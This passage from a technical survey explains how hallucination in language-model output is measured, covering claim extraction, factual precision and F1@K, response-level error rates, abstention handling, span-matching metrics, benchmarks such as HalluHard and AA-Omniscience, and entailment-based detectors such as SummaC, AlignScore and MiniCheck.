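*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) replaces ratings with three formulas. Completeness is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the claims together support the original text. Correctness, which corresponds to soundness, is the share of claims that follow from the text. Semantic entropy rewards claims that differ from each other. The classifier groups claims that overlap in meaning, and the entropy is −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in group *C*. Seven distinct claims about the bridge give log 7, or 1.95 with natural logarithms. An undivided answer gets perfect scores for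 completeness and correctness but has an entropy of zero.

Entropy is misleading by itself. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy of the models Huang tested (2.62) but only 11% correctness, because it produced many different claims that the text didn't contain. A much smaller model that Huang trained for the task reached 94% completeness and 99% correctness. But the classifier may not transfer well to other material. It was over 99% accurate on Huang's own test data but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

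Hand checks suggest that capable extractors rarely misstate the response. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that departed factually from the original response. Another 13 claims (3.2%) were unclear on their own. Omissions can be a larger problem with small models. In *Peerify* (2026), a study of claims in peer reviews, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 0.71, against 0.92 for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.89, which implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. The researchers still chose it, partly because it was cheaper.

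### Vague claims, shared names and padding

A vague claim may be impossible to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a named journal carried a systematic review in 2019 about how nicotine's reinforcing effects differ between men and women. Without a title or an author, annotators could not tell which review the claim referred to. When annotators checked 320 VeriScore claims against search results, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted. For 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. Vague wording explains some of these cases and weak search results explain others, so an evaluator should not count all of the 45% of claims that weren't supported as model errors.

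A false claim can also pass the check because it is vague. "He was a director" is true of many people, so a checker may find support for it on the wrong person's page.

Even a full name does not always show which person a claim is about. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's birth date, 1936, and the football figure's date of death, 1970. Wikipedia supported each claim, so the biography got a FActScore of 100%, although no such person existed.

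Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. They tested it on names that several people share, giving each model Wikipedia passages that could describe more than one of them. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

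| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu on the first measure and lost to it on the second. It was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at distinguishing between the people in them. These models are old and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how current systems perform. The measurement is still flawed, because checking claims one at a time can't reveal that they are about different people. The risk is greatest when the reference is a large collection or the open web, and small when it is a single document about one subject.

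Grouping by person doesn't catch false connections between facts. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. An extractor has to keep the "because" as a separate claim, as claim 6 does with the link between the closure and the collision.

Trivial claims raise the score without adding information. Adding "the bridge is a bridge" and "Ada Marsh is a person" raises the bridge answer's score from 5/7 (71%) to 7/9 (78%). In general, adding *k* trivial claims changes a score of *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*). Low scores rise the most, so padding also narrows the gap between good and bad systems. The same two claims would raise the score of a response with one supported claim out of seven from 14% to 33%.

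Extractors do produce such claims. Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" among the claims SAFE extracted, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as an example of what FActScore's prompt can produce. Tests of soundness and completeness don't catch these claims, because the claims follow from the response and adding them leaves nothing out. A test for redundancy can catch them, because other claims already imply them.

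Repeating an error, by contrast, lowers the score. If the extractor states the collision in three ways, the bridge answer's score falls to 5 out of 9 (56%), the same as if the evaluator had given the collision triple weight.

### How much the extractor changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect directly. They took a fixed set of biographies by 12 language models, prepared the claims in five ways, and gave them all to the same checker.

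| How they prepared the claims | Claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Split, then add context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Add context, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Joint method, short versions | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| Joint method, versions with context | 36.0 | 47.7% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they have the same number of claims and differ only in wording. Adding context raised the score by 13 points. The joint method writes a short and a longer version of each claim in a single model call. When the checker saw the longer version, its verdict changed from false to true for about 16% of claims and from true to false for about 3%. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun.

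When the checker received the context separately, as in DnDScore, the scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%. The highest came from adding context before splitting, which can produce the same claim, such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", from several sentences. CORE, a filter by Jiang and colleagues that keeps distinct and informative claims, lowered that score only to 59.2%. When the text was split without adding context, CORE removed almost half of the claims but changed the score by less than a point. This suggests that repetition doesn't always distort the score much, although CORE missed some duplicates.

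These differences are large enough to hide a real difference between two models. It is unclear which score is right, because Wanner and colleagues had no human verdicts on the new claims. Their checker was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It rejected "She has appeared in several television series" in a biography of Susan Sarandon, even though its prompt template names the subject of the biography. A stronger checker might depend less on the wording.

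Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested three extraction methods on the 157 ChatGPT biographies, using a large 2026 Qwen model both to extract the claims and to check them. The average difference from the human scores was 8.2 points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. Biographies are easy to split, though. On 200 responses about more varied and abstract topics, RefChecker, which reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198 claims, while VeriScore extracted 10,686. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use the same extractor, prompt and settings for both, and publish the average number of claims along with the score.

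### When splitting helps the checker

Splitting a response can make checking easier because the checker has less to consider at once and can search for one fact at a time, but it also creates more opportunities for error. Most experiments on splitting use a single verdict for a sentence or response, which counts as supported only if every piece is. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with seven claims will pass 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the time.

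Magomere and colleagues found that both very fine and very coarse splits did badly. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, and averaged it over six test settings. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore's prompt produced 23 claims per text and reached 64%. DyDecomp, a method that learns when to split, produced fewer than two and reached 65%. VeriScore's prompt and an extractor that Magomere and colleagues trained each produced about eight, and reached 70% and 71%. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the checker caught only 8% of the unsupported answers when it used DyDecomp's coarse claims, against 50% with the trained extractor's. The methods differed in more than the number of claims, so the results don't show that eight is the best number in general. The trained extractor had also learned from the verdicts of the checker used in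 the tests, and it generally did less well with another checker.

When a statement is short and the evidence is already at hand, checking it whole often works better than splitting it. In tests by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, a large Qwen model reached an F1 of 86.2% on whole statements and between 81.1% and 85.9% on split ones. The gap was wider with a smaller Qwen model, and came mainly from wrongly rejecting supported statements. They point to the same pattern in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2025), which found that errors in extracting claims can mislead a strong checker.

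Huang's results are similar. The best of seven checkers had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on whole claims, 73.3% after GPT-4 split them and 72.4% after Huang's own model did. GPT-4's splits helped three of the other checkers by about a percentage point or less. The splits from Huang's model made all seven slightly worse, even though the model had scored highly for completeness and correctness.

None of these three experiments tested factual precision, which doesn't require every piece to pass. One wrong verdict on a piece of the bridge answer changes its factual precision by a seventh, but could reverse an all-or-nothing verdict on the whole answer. Someone who wants to know what share of a long response is supported has to split it, but can usually check a short statement whole if they only need to accept or reject it.

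## Claim-level, span-level and response-level scores

The formula that turns claim verdicts into a score can change the result a great deal. If the evaluator allows rounding, five of the seven claims in the bridge answer are supported, but a response-level measure counts the whole answer as hallucinated.

### Factual precision and F1@K

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response and *N* the number of unsupported ones. Factual precision is *S*/(*S* + *N*), which is 5/7, or 0.71, for the bridge answer. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its responses, excluding prompts it declined to answer.

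As Min and colleagues acknowledge, a model can raise this score by writing less. If the bridge answer had stopped after its first sentence, it would have made two claims, both supported, and scored 100%.

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, proposed F1@K to give credit for the number of supported claims in a response. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported claims that a full response should contain. Precision is *S*/(*S* + *N*) as before, recall is min(*S*/*K*, 1), and F1@K is their harmonic mean. A response with no supported claims scores zero. With *K* = 10, the bridge answer has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.59. Its first sentence alone would have a recall of 0.2 and an F1@K of 0.33, so the fuller answer now scores higher.

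Recall is a weaker measure here than usual because any *K* supported claims earn full recall, even if the response leaves out the one fact the user needed. The choice of *K* can also decide which of two responses scores higher. Suppose one response makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 20, of which 12 are supported. The shorter response scores higher with *K* = 5 (1.00 to 0.75) but lower with *K* = 20 (0.40 to 0.60).

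F1@K can also reward adding claims that are probably unsupported. When *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*). Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the bridge answer with *K* = 10, that threshold is 29%. Under factual precision, the threshold is the current score, 71%. It is therefore best to publish precision alongside F1@K. Neither measure prevents a model from padding a response with trivial claims.

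### Averaging over several responses

A test usually covers many responses, and there is more than one way to combine their scores. Suppose a model writes two responses, one with 2 claims and the other with 38, and each has exactly one wrong claim.

| What the headline counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among all claims | 2/40 | 5% |
| Average share of wrong claims per response | (1/2 + 1/38)/2 | 26% |
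| Responses with at least one wrong claim | 2/2 | 100% |

All three figures are correct. The first is the chance that a claim picked at random is wrong, and it depends mostly on long responses because they contain most of the claims. The second, which FActScore uses, gives every response the same weight, so the error in the short response counts 19 times as much as the one in the long response. The third suits someone who will pass on whole responses without editing them, since a single error may cause trouble.

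A response with no checkable claims has a factual precision of 0/0, so an evaluator who averages by response has to either leave it out or assign it a value, and should state which. Publishing the number of claims and errors in each response lets readers calculate any of these figures.

### From a claim error rate to a response error rate

Suppose each claim in a response has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent. All *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the response has a 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. With a claim-level error rate of 2%, that chance is 18% for a response with 10 claims, 55% for one with 40, and 87% for one with 100.

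Errors are rarely independent, though. Some subjects are much harder than others. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. One error can also lead to others. A biography with an invented television role may go on to describe the programme, the character and the reviews. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again later.

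For a given claim-level error rate, fewer responses contain an error when errors cluster. Suppose half of a model's responses are on easy subjects and have no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 4% per claim. The overall rate is 2%, but with 40 claims per response, only 40% of responses contain an error, compared with 55% if every claim had the same 2% error rate.

Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a model-written biography were wrong more often than those near the start. They suggest that models begin with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors affect later claims. An error rate measured on short responses may therefore be too low for long ones.

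Real figures show how far off the formula can be. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares two GPT-5 models with older ones, gives both kinds of rate.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
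| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking, these numbers imply about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one, but OpenAI reports 4.8%. The reported figure is lower partly because it counts only major errors. Errors may also cluster in the same responses, but the chart doesn't show how much of the remaining difference this explains. An evaluator who wants a response-level rate should measure it directly.

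The chart also shows that the unit can affect a comparison between models. The o3 model did slightly better than GPT-4o when scored by claim but slightly worse when scored by response. These small differences could be noise, but o3 also wrote more claims per response, which would produce this pattern. The unit also affects the size of an improvement. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 65% fewer incorrect claims and 78% fewer responses with a major incorrect claim.

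Some tests correct for response length. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Long answers would otherwise have an advantage because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. Longer answers tend to score worse when the measure is the share of responses with any error, but OpenAI's description of its hallucination test for Astra mentions no adjustment for length.

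### Abstention and severity

A model that declines to answer makes no false claims, and an evaluator can count that response as a success, a failure or neither. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. FActScore excludes those prompts and gives ChatGPT 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%. If declined prompts scored zero instead, ChatGPT would fall to 50.0% and InstructGPT to 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 16 points to 8.

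Leaving abstentions out of the score makes sense if the user can easily look elsewhere, but scoring them as zero makes more sense if the user needs an answer. F1@K gives them zero automatically because an abstention has no supported claims. A response-level error rate that includes abstentions counts them as successes, so a model that refused every question would have an error rate of 0%. Under any of these rules, the score means little without the share of prompts that the model answered.

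Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The change would therefore look like an improvement if only correct answers were counted and a decline if only incorrect ones were.

Severity is harder to handle. Factual precision gives every claim equal weight, and under an any-error rule even a misspelled name fails a response. OpenAI's chart avoids this at the response level by counting only major errors. WikiBio-GPT3, one of the benchmarks that Belikova and Rykov survey, labels sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. Either approach is better than treating all errors alike, provided that the evaluator defines "major" before seeing the results. An evaluator who defines it afterwards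 may be tempted to classify embarrassing errors as minor.

Reporting different kinds of error separately can be more informative. Fan and colleagues asked models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked both the citation and whether the source supported the claim. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong in 38.6% of claims and failed the support check in 83.9%. With search, the rates fell to 7.0% and 29.5%, so a substantial share of claims still went beyond what the cited source said. An invented detail attributed to a real paper may take a reader an hour to find, compared with seconds for a nonexistent paper.

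Claim-level scores also miss errors of omission. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and had people assess the answers to 22 of the questions. Some chatbots gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK. A statement about English rules may be supported by an English source and still mislead someone in Scotland. Assessing whole answers can catch both this problem and day-to-day changes, but it requires more judgment than checking individual claims.

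### Scoring spans

Span-level scores measure whether a detector marked the right words, so they need a rule for comparing two marked stretches of text. In the bridge answer, two annotators might find the same error but mark it differently, one marking "after a collision" and the other only "collision".

Exact-match F1 counts a predicted span as correct only if its boundaries are identical to those of a reference span. Character F1 calculates precision and recall over individual characters, and character IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of characters marked in both the prediction and the reference by the number marked in either. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, in which precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and recall is the share of reference spans that contain an entire predicted span.

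| Predicted span | Reference span | Exact-match F1 | Character F1 | Character IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "collision" | "after a collision" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1 |
| "after a collision" | "collision" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0 |

Span Coverage F1 is deliberately one-sided. It accepts a prediction that is narrower than the reference and rejects one that is wider.

Belikova and Rykov tested how much this matters on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps every annotator's spans instead of merging them. It has 154 examples with about 11 sets of spans each. They treated each annotator's spans in turn as the prediction and built two references from the other annotators' spans. The narrower reference contained the characters marked by a majority of the other annotators, and the wider one contained every character marked by any of them. They also ran a stress test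 with an artificial detector that marked a single character inside each reference span.

| Measure | Majority reference | Wider reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The predictions are the same in the first two columns. When the reference widens, exact-match F1 falls by three quarters because the boundaries rarely match, while Span Coverage F1 nearly doubles because more of the predictions fit inside it. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the annotators had become much worse or much better.

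The "detector" in the first two columns is also a person. If a human annotator scores only 0.288 against the consensus of the others, an automatic detector with a similar exact-match score may still be good at finding errors but draw their boundaries differently.

In the stress test, a detector that marks one character per span covers about 3% of the annotated text but still gets a perfect Span Coverage F1. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap, such as character F1 or IoU. This is good advice, because the two scores show whether a detector found the errors and how much of each one it marked.

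Character-based measures are also flawed because they give longer errors more weight. In the bridge answer, "the longest bridge in the county" has 32 characters and "after a collision" has 17. A detector that finds only the first has a character recall of 65%, and one that finds only the second has 35%. A wrong year counts as only four characters, however important the year is.

### What published rates count

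Published rates differ in their units and denominators, and often in how the developers chose the prompts. OpenAI measures a response-level rate on user-flagged conversations, and also how often GPT-6 Astra repeats the error that the user flagged. It warns that these rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

It also reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but choosing prompts on which earlier models failed puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model that made as many errors on different questions would look better on such a test. The second measure is particularly prone to this bias, because a new model can avoid the flagged error and make a different one.

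Figures from two system cards may not be comparable even for the same model, so comparisons within one card are safer. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% by claim and 7.3% by response, again counting only major errors at the response level. OpenAI's earlier chart had 4.5% and 4.8%, so the claim-level rate fell by about three quarters while the response-level rate rose by about half. Changes in the prompts, the grader or the model version could have contributed.

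#### HalluHard

HalluHard's headline hallucination rate combines claim-level and response-level percentages. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues report the percentage of hallucinated claims. For programming, they report the percentage of hallucinated responses, because a function that looks nonexistent when checked alone may have been defined elsewhere in the response. They then average the four percentages. The table shows two models with web search; newer versions have since replaced both.

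| Model | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Programming (responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

The average is convenient for ranking models, but it isn't the probability of any particular event. Excluding programming would change the averages to 30.6% and 45.7% and widen the gap between the models from 8 to 15 percentage points.

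To save money, Fan and colleagues check at most five randomly chosen claims from each response. This keeps long responses from dominating the result, which makes it similar to an average by response. Sampling the pair of responses with 2 and 38 claims this way would give, on average, about 1.1 wrong claims out of 7, or 16%, which is between the 5% and the 26% above.

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims also reduces the advantage of a model that makes fewer, less informative claims. This gives each response equal weight but gives no credit for additional true claims, so a model that writes five safe sentences can still beat one that writes thirty useful ones. The rate also doesn't show how many errors a reader will meet, because a longer response with the same rate contains more unsupported claims. On the legal questions, without search, Opus 4.5 had nearly the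 same rate at low and high reasoning effort, 46.2% and 44.8%, but its sampled claims cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, up from 734 at low effort. They note that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer responses.

Hallucination rates on HalluHard are high partly because the questions are hard and partly because a true claim counts as hallucinated if the source it cites doesn't support it. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, an older test on well-documented topics, even without web access. GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% on HalluHard, also without web access.

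#### AA-Omniscience

The "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience has an unusual denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics. Models must answer from memory and are instructed to abstain unless they are confident. A judge model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" covers answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.

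The hallucination rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), where *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The denominator leaves out the *c* correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer rather than a partially correct one or none. A model that answers most questions correctly can therefore have a high rate while making few errors.

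| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 16 |
| Not attempted | 8 | 64 |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 12% | 16% |
| Incorrect, as a share of attempted questions | 13% | 44% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |

Model Y has a third of Model X's hallucination rate even though it gives more wrong answers. Other tests divide by the number of attempted questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, subtracts abstentions from the number of responses when it calculates how often a model gets the basic facts about a subject wrong.

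Current models resemble the invented ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' update of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct. It also has the highest net score, 67, calculated as 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). The difference between the two figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Dividing this by the 21% that were not correct gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy and net score but only 15th on the hallucination measure, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!*

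The lowest hallucination rate on the updated test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A Tom's Hardware headline, in Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". The 4% means only that, of the questions Carbon didn't get right, it answered about one in 25 incorrectly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. Third place, at 8%, went to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, with 1%.

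The hallucination rate is still useful to someone building a system that can search the web when the model's answer is uncertain, because such a system depends on the model abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues make this argument about Claude 4.5 Haiku, which they place among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, so without a search tool it would have given more wrong answers than right ones.

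The net score balances the two concerns by adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each incorrect answer. A model gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Users should want a higher threshold if a wrong answer would harm them more than a right one would help. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 75% when *w* = 3. Always abstaining gives a net score of zero, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Scores from the original and updated versions aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

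## How detectors check a claim against a reference

Every score described so far depends on judging individual claims. Reference-based detectors differ mainly in where the reference comes from, how much of it they process at once, and whether the evaluator can change the rule for deciding if a claim is supported.

### Entailment classifiers

Many detectors build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An entailment classifier takes a premise (here, a piece of the source) and a hypothesis (the claim). It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. These labels mean that the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined.

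Researchers trained the early classifiers mostly on pairs of single sentences, and these classifiers could fail badly on longer texts. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the article. When a classifier received the whole article and summary, it put the probability that the article entailed the summary at 0.91. When it compared the last sentence with each sentence of the article separately, the highest probability was 0.04.

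Their method therefore splits the source into chunks, pairs each chunk with each summary sentence, runs the classifier on every pair, and keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence. The table shows how this could work for two claims from the bridge answer, with invented scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Source sentence | "The Harlow Bridge is the longest bridge in its county" | "The Harlow Bridge reopened two years after its 2019 closure" |
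|---|---|---|
| The Harlow Bridge, designed by Ada Marsh, opened in 1932. | 0.01 / 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.95 / 0.04 |
| It is 410 metres long. | 0.08 / 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 |
| It closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened in 2021. | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.74 / 0.20 / 0.06 |

The best entailment scores are 0.08 for "longest" and 0.74 for "two years". With a threshold of 0.5, "longest" counts as unsupported and "two years" as supported, but with a threshold of 0.8, both count as unsupported. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using examples that people had labelled. An evaluator with new material can do the same with a small labelled sample, as long as they measure the detector's accuracy on different examples.

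SummaC averages the best score for each sentence in the summary. In the article's example, two sentences score almost 1 and one scores almost 0, so the average is 0.67. Someone who wants claim-level verdicts should apply the threshold to each sentence's score before averaging, because the average alone doesn't show that one sentence scored almost 0.

Keeping only the best chunk makes sense because one passage is enough to support a claim. But the detector will then accept a claim that any passage supports, even when another passage contradicts it. A long source also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each irrelevant chunk had a 1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, and the errors were independent, an unsupported claim would pass about 40% of the time against a source of 50 chunks. Laban and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a second version that learns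 from the whole distribution of scores instead of the maximum. Its balanced accuracy over six datasets was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the first, but its results are harder to trace to a particular source sentence.

Chunk size can also affect accuracy. One classifier's balanced accuracy rose from 56% on whole texts to 70% on pairs of sentences, while another, trained on more varied data, scored 72% either way. Small chunks can also remove context that the classifier needs. "It closed for repairs in 2019" does not identify what closed, and if the source had given the closure and the reopening in separate sentences, neither alone would support "two years".

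Most later detectors use only the entailment score, so they do not distinguish contradicted claims from undetermined ones. This did not reduce SummaC's accuracy, but an evaluator who wants to report the two separately has to keep all three probabilities.

### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the same basic procedure but uses a model with much broader training. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes its 4.7 million training examples, which come from seven kinds of task, including question answering, paraphrasing and summarization. Each example is converted into a context, a claim and a label. To check a response, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), scores each sentence of the response against every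 chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. The whole bridge source fits into one chunk, so the model has the context needed to resolve the pronoun "it".

Small changes in wording or format can mislead AlignScore. When Wang and colleagues gave it a source that put the elevation of some mountains at about "2,000 ft", a claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score of another claim. They removed poor examples from the training data, added variations in names and numbers, and retrained the system on about a tenth as much data. It did better than the original on all four of their benchmarks. It is worth testing a small checker with a few harmless changes of format before using it on figures.

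MiniCheck is a small model that labels a claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Its developers wanted it to notice one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence and to combine facts from different parts of the document. Existing training data had few such cases, so they made their own with help from GPT-4, using two methods described in *MiniCheck* (2024).

One way starts with a claim written by a person, such as "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 2019". A language model splits the claim into two facts, and GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. For the closure, the pair might be "The bridge closed the year after the town's centenary" and "The town celebrated its centenary in 2018". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all four sentences and so supports the claim.

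To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences, such as the one giving the date of the centenary. The developers check that the remaining information doesn't establish the closure date and then pair this new document with the original claim. They also pair it with the shorter claim "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932", which it still supports. The original claim and the new document therefore each appear in both supported and unsupported examples, so a model can't learn to tell the two kinds apart just by noticing that the document and the claim are about the same bridge.

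The other way starts with a real document, so that the training texts are more natural. The developers cut it into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarizes each in a sentence. They then remove a chunk's sentences one at a time and check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two chunks, since documents often repeat important information in different words.

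The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on 14,000 of these synthetic pairs and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset. On a benchmark of about 13,000 claims, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

When there are several documents, MiniCheck checks the claim against each one and keeps the best result, with a threshold of 0.5. This assumes that a single document contains all the evidence needed to support the claim. If one news article reported the bridge's closure and another its reopening, the "two years" claim would fail against each article unless the evaluator joined them into one document.

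A later version with 7 billion parameters is now the usual choice. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors, including this version and AlignScore, on six kinds of task.

### Word-level taggers

MiniCheck can reject "it closed in 2019 after a collision", but showing which words are wrong takes a word-level tagger. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained one on RAGTruth, the collection of responses in which Niu and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported spans. In one of these responses, the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data. The source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", so the annotators marked "highest 75%", and the marked span became a training example.

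LettuceDetect takes the source, question and response together as input, up to 4,096 tokens. The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens, so no example had to be split. The model estimates the probability that each token in the response is hallucinated, then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. In the bridge answer, it should ideally mark only "the longest bridge in the county" and "after a collision".

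Niu and colleagues had already trained a detector on the same data, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters that writes out the unsupported spans as text. The larger LettuceDetect model is about a thirtieth of the size and scored higher on RAGTruth's test responses, with an F1 of 79.2% against 78.7% for whole responses and 58.9% against 52.7% for spans. LettuceDetect now has versions in seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic. The training data for these two languages consists of deliberately hallucinated answers written by a language model, with the wrong words labelled.

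A tagger works without first splitting the response into claims, which removes a source of error. But to compute factual precision, the evaluator still needs a list of claims and a rule for matching the tagged spans to them. For example, the evaluator could reasonably fail the claim about the collision if the tagger marks only "collision".

Trained detectors also apply the rule for what counts as supported that annotators used to label their training data. A tagger trained on RAGTruth will tend to flag added information even when it may be true, because the annotators marked such additions. An evaluator who wants a more lenient rule would have to retrain the model or filter its output.

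### Prompted judge models

A judge model can follow a new rule for what counts as support as soon as someone adds it to the prompt, which also contains the source, the claim and the permitted verdicts. For the bridge, the rule might allow rounding within 5% and calculations whose inputs all appear in the source. The judge can also return "contradicted" and "undetermined" as separate verdicts, or copy out the unsupported words.

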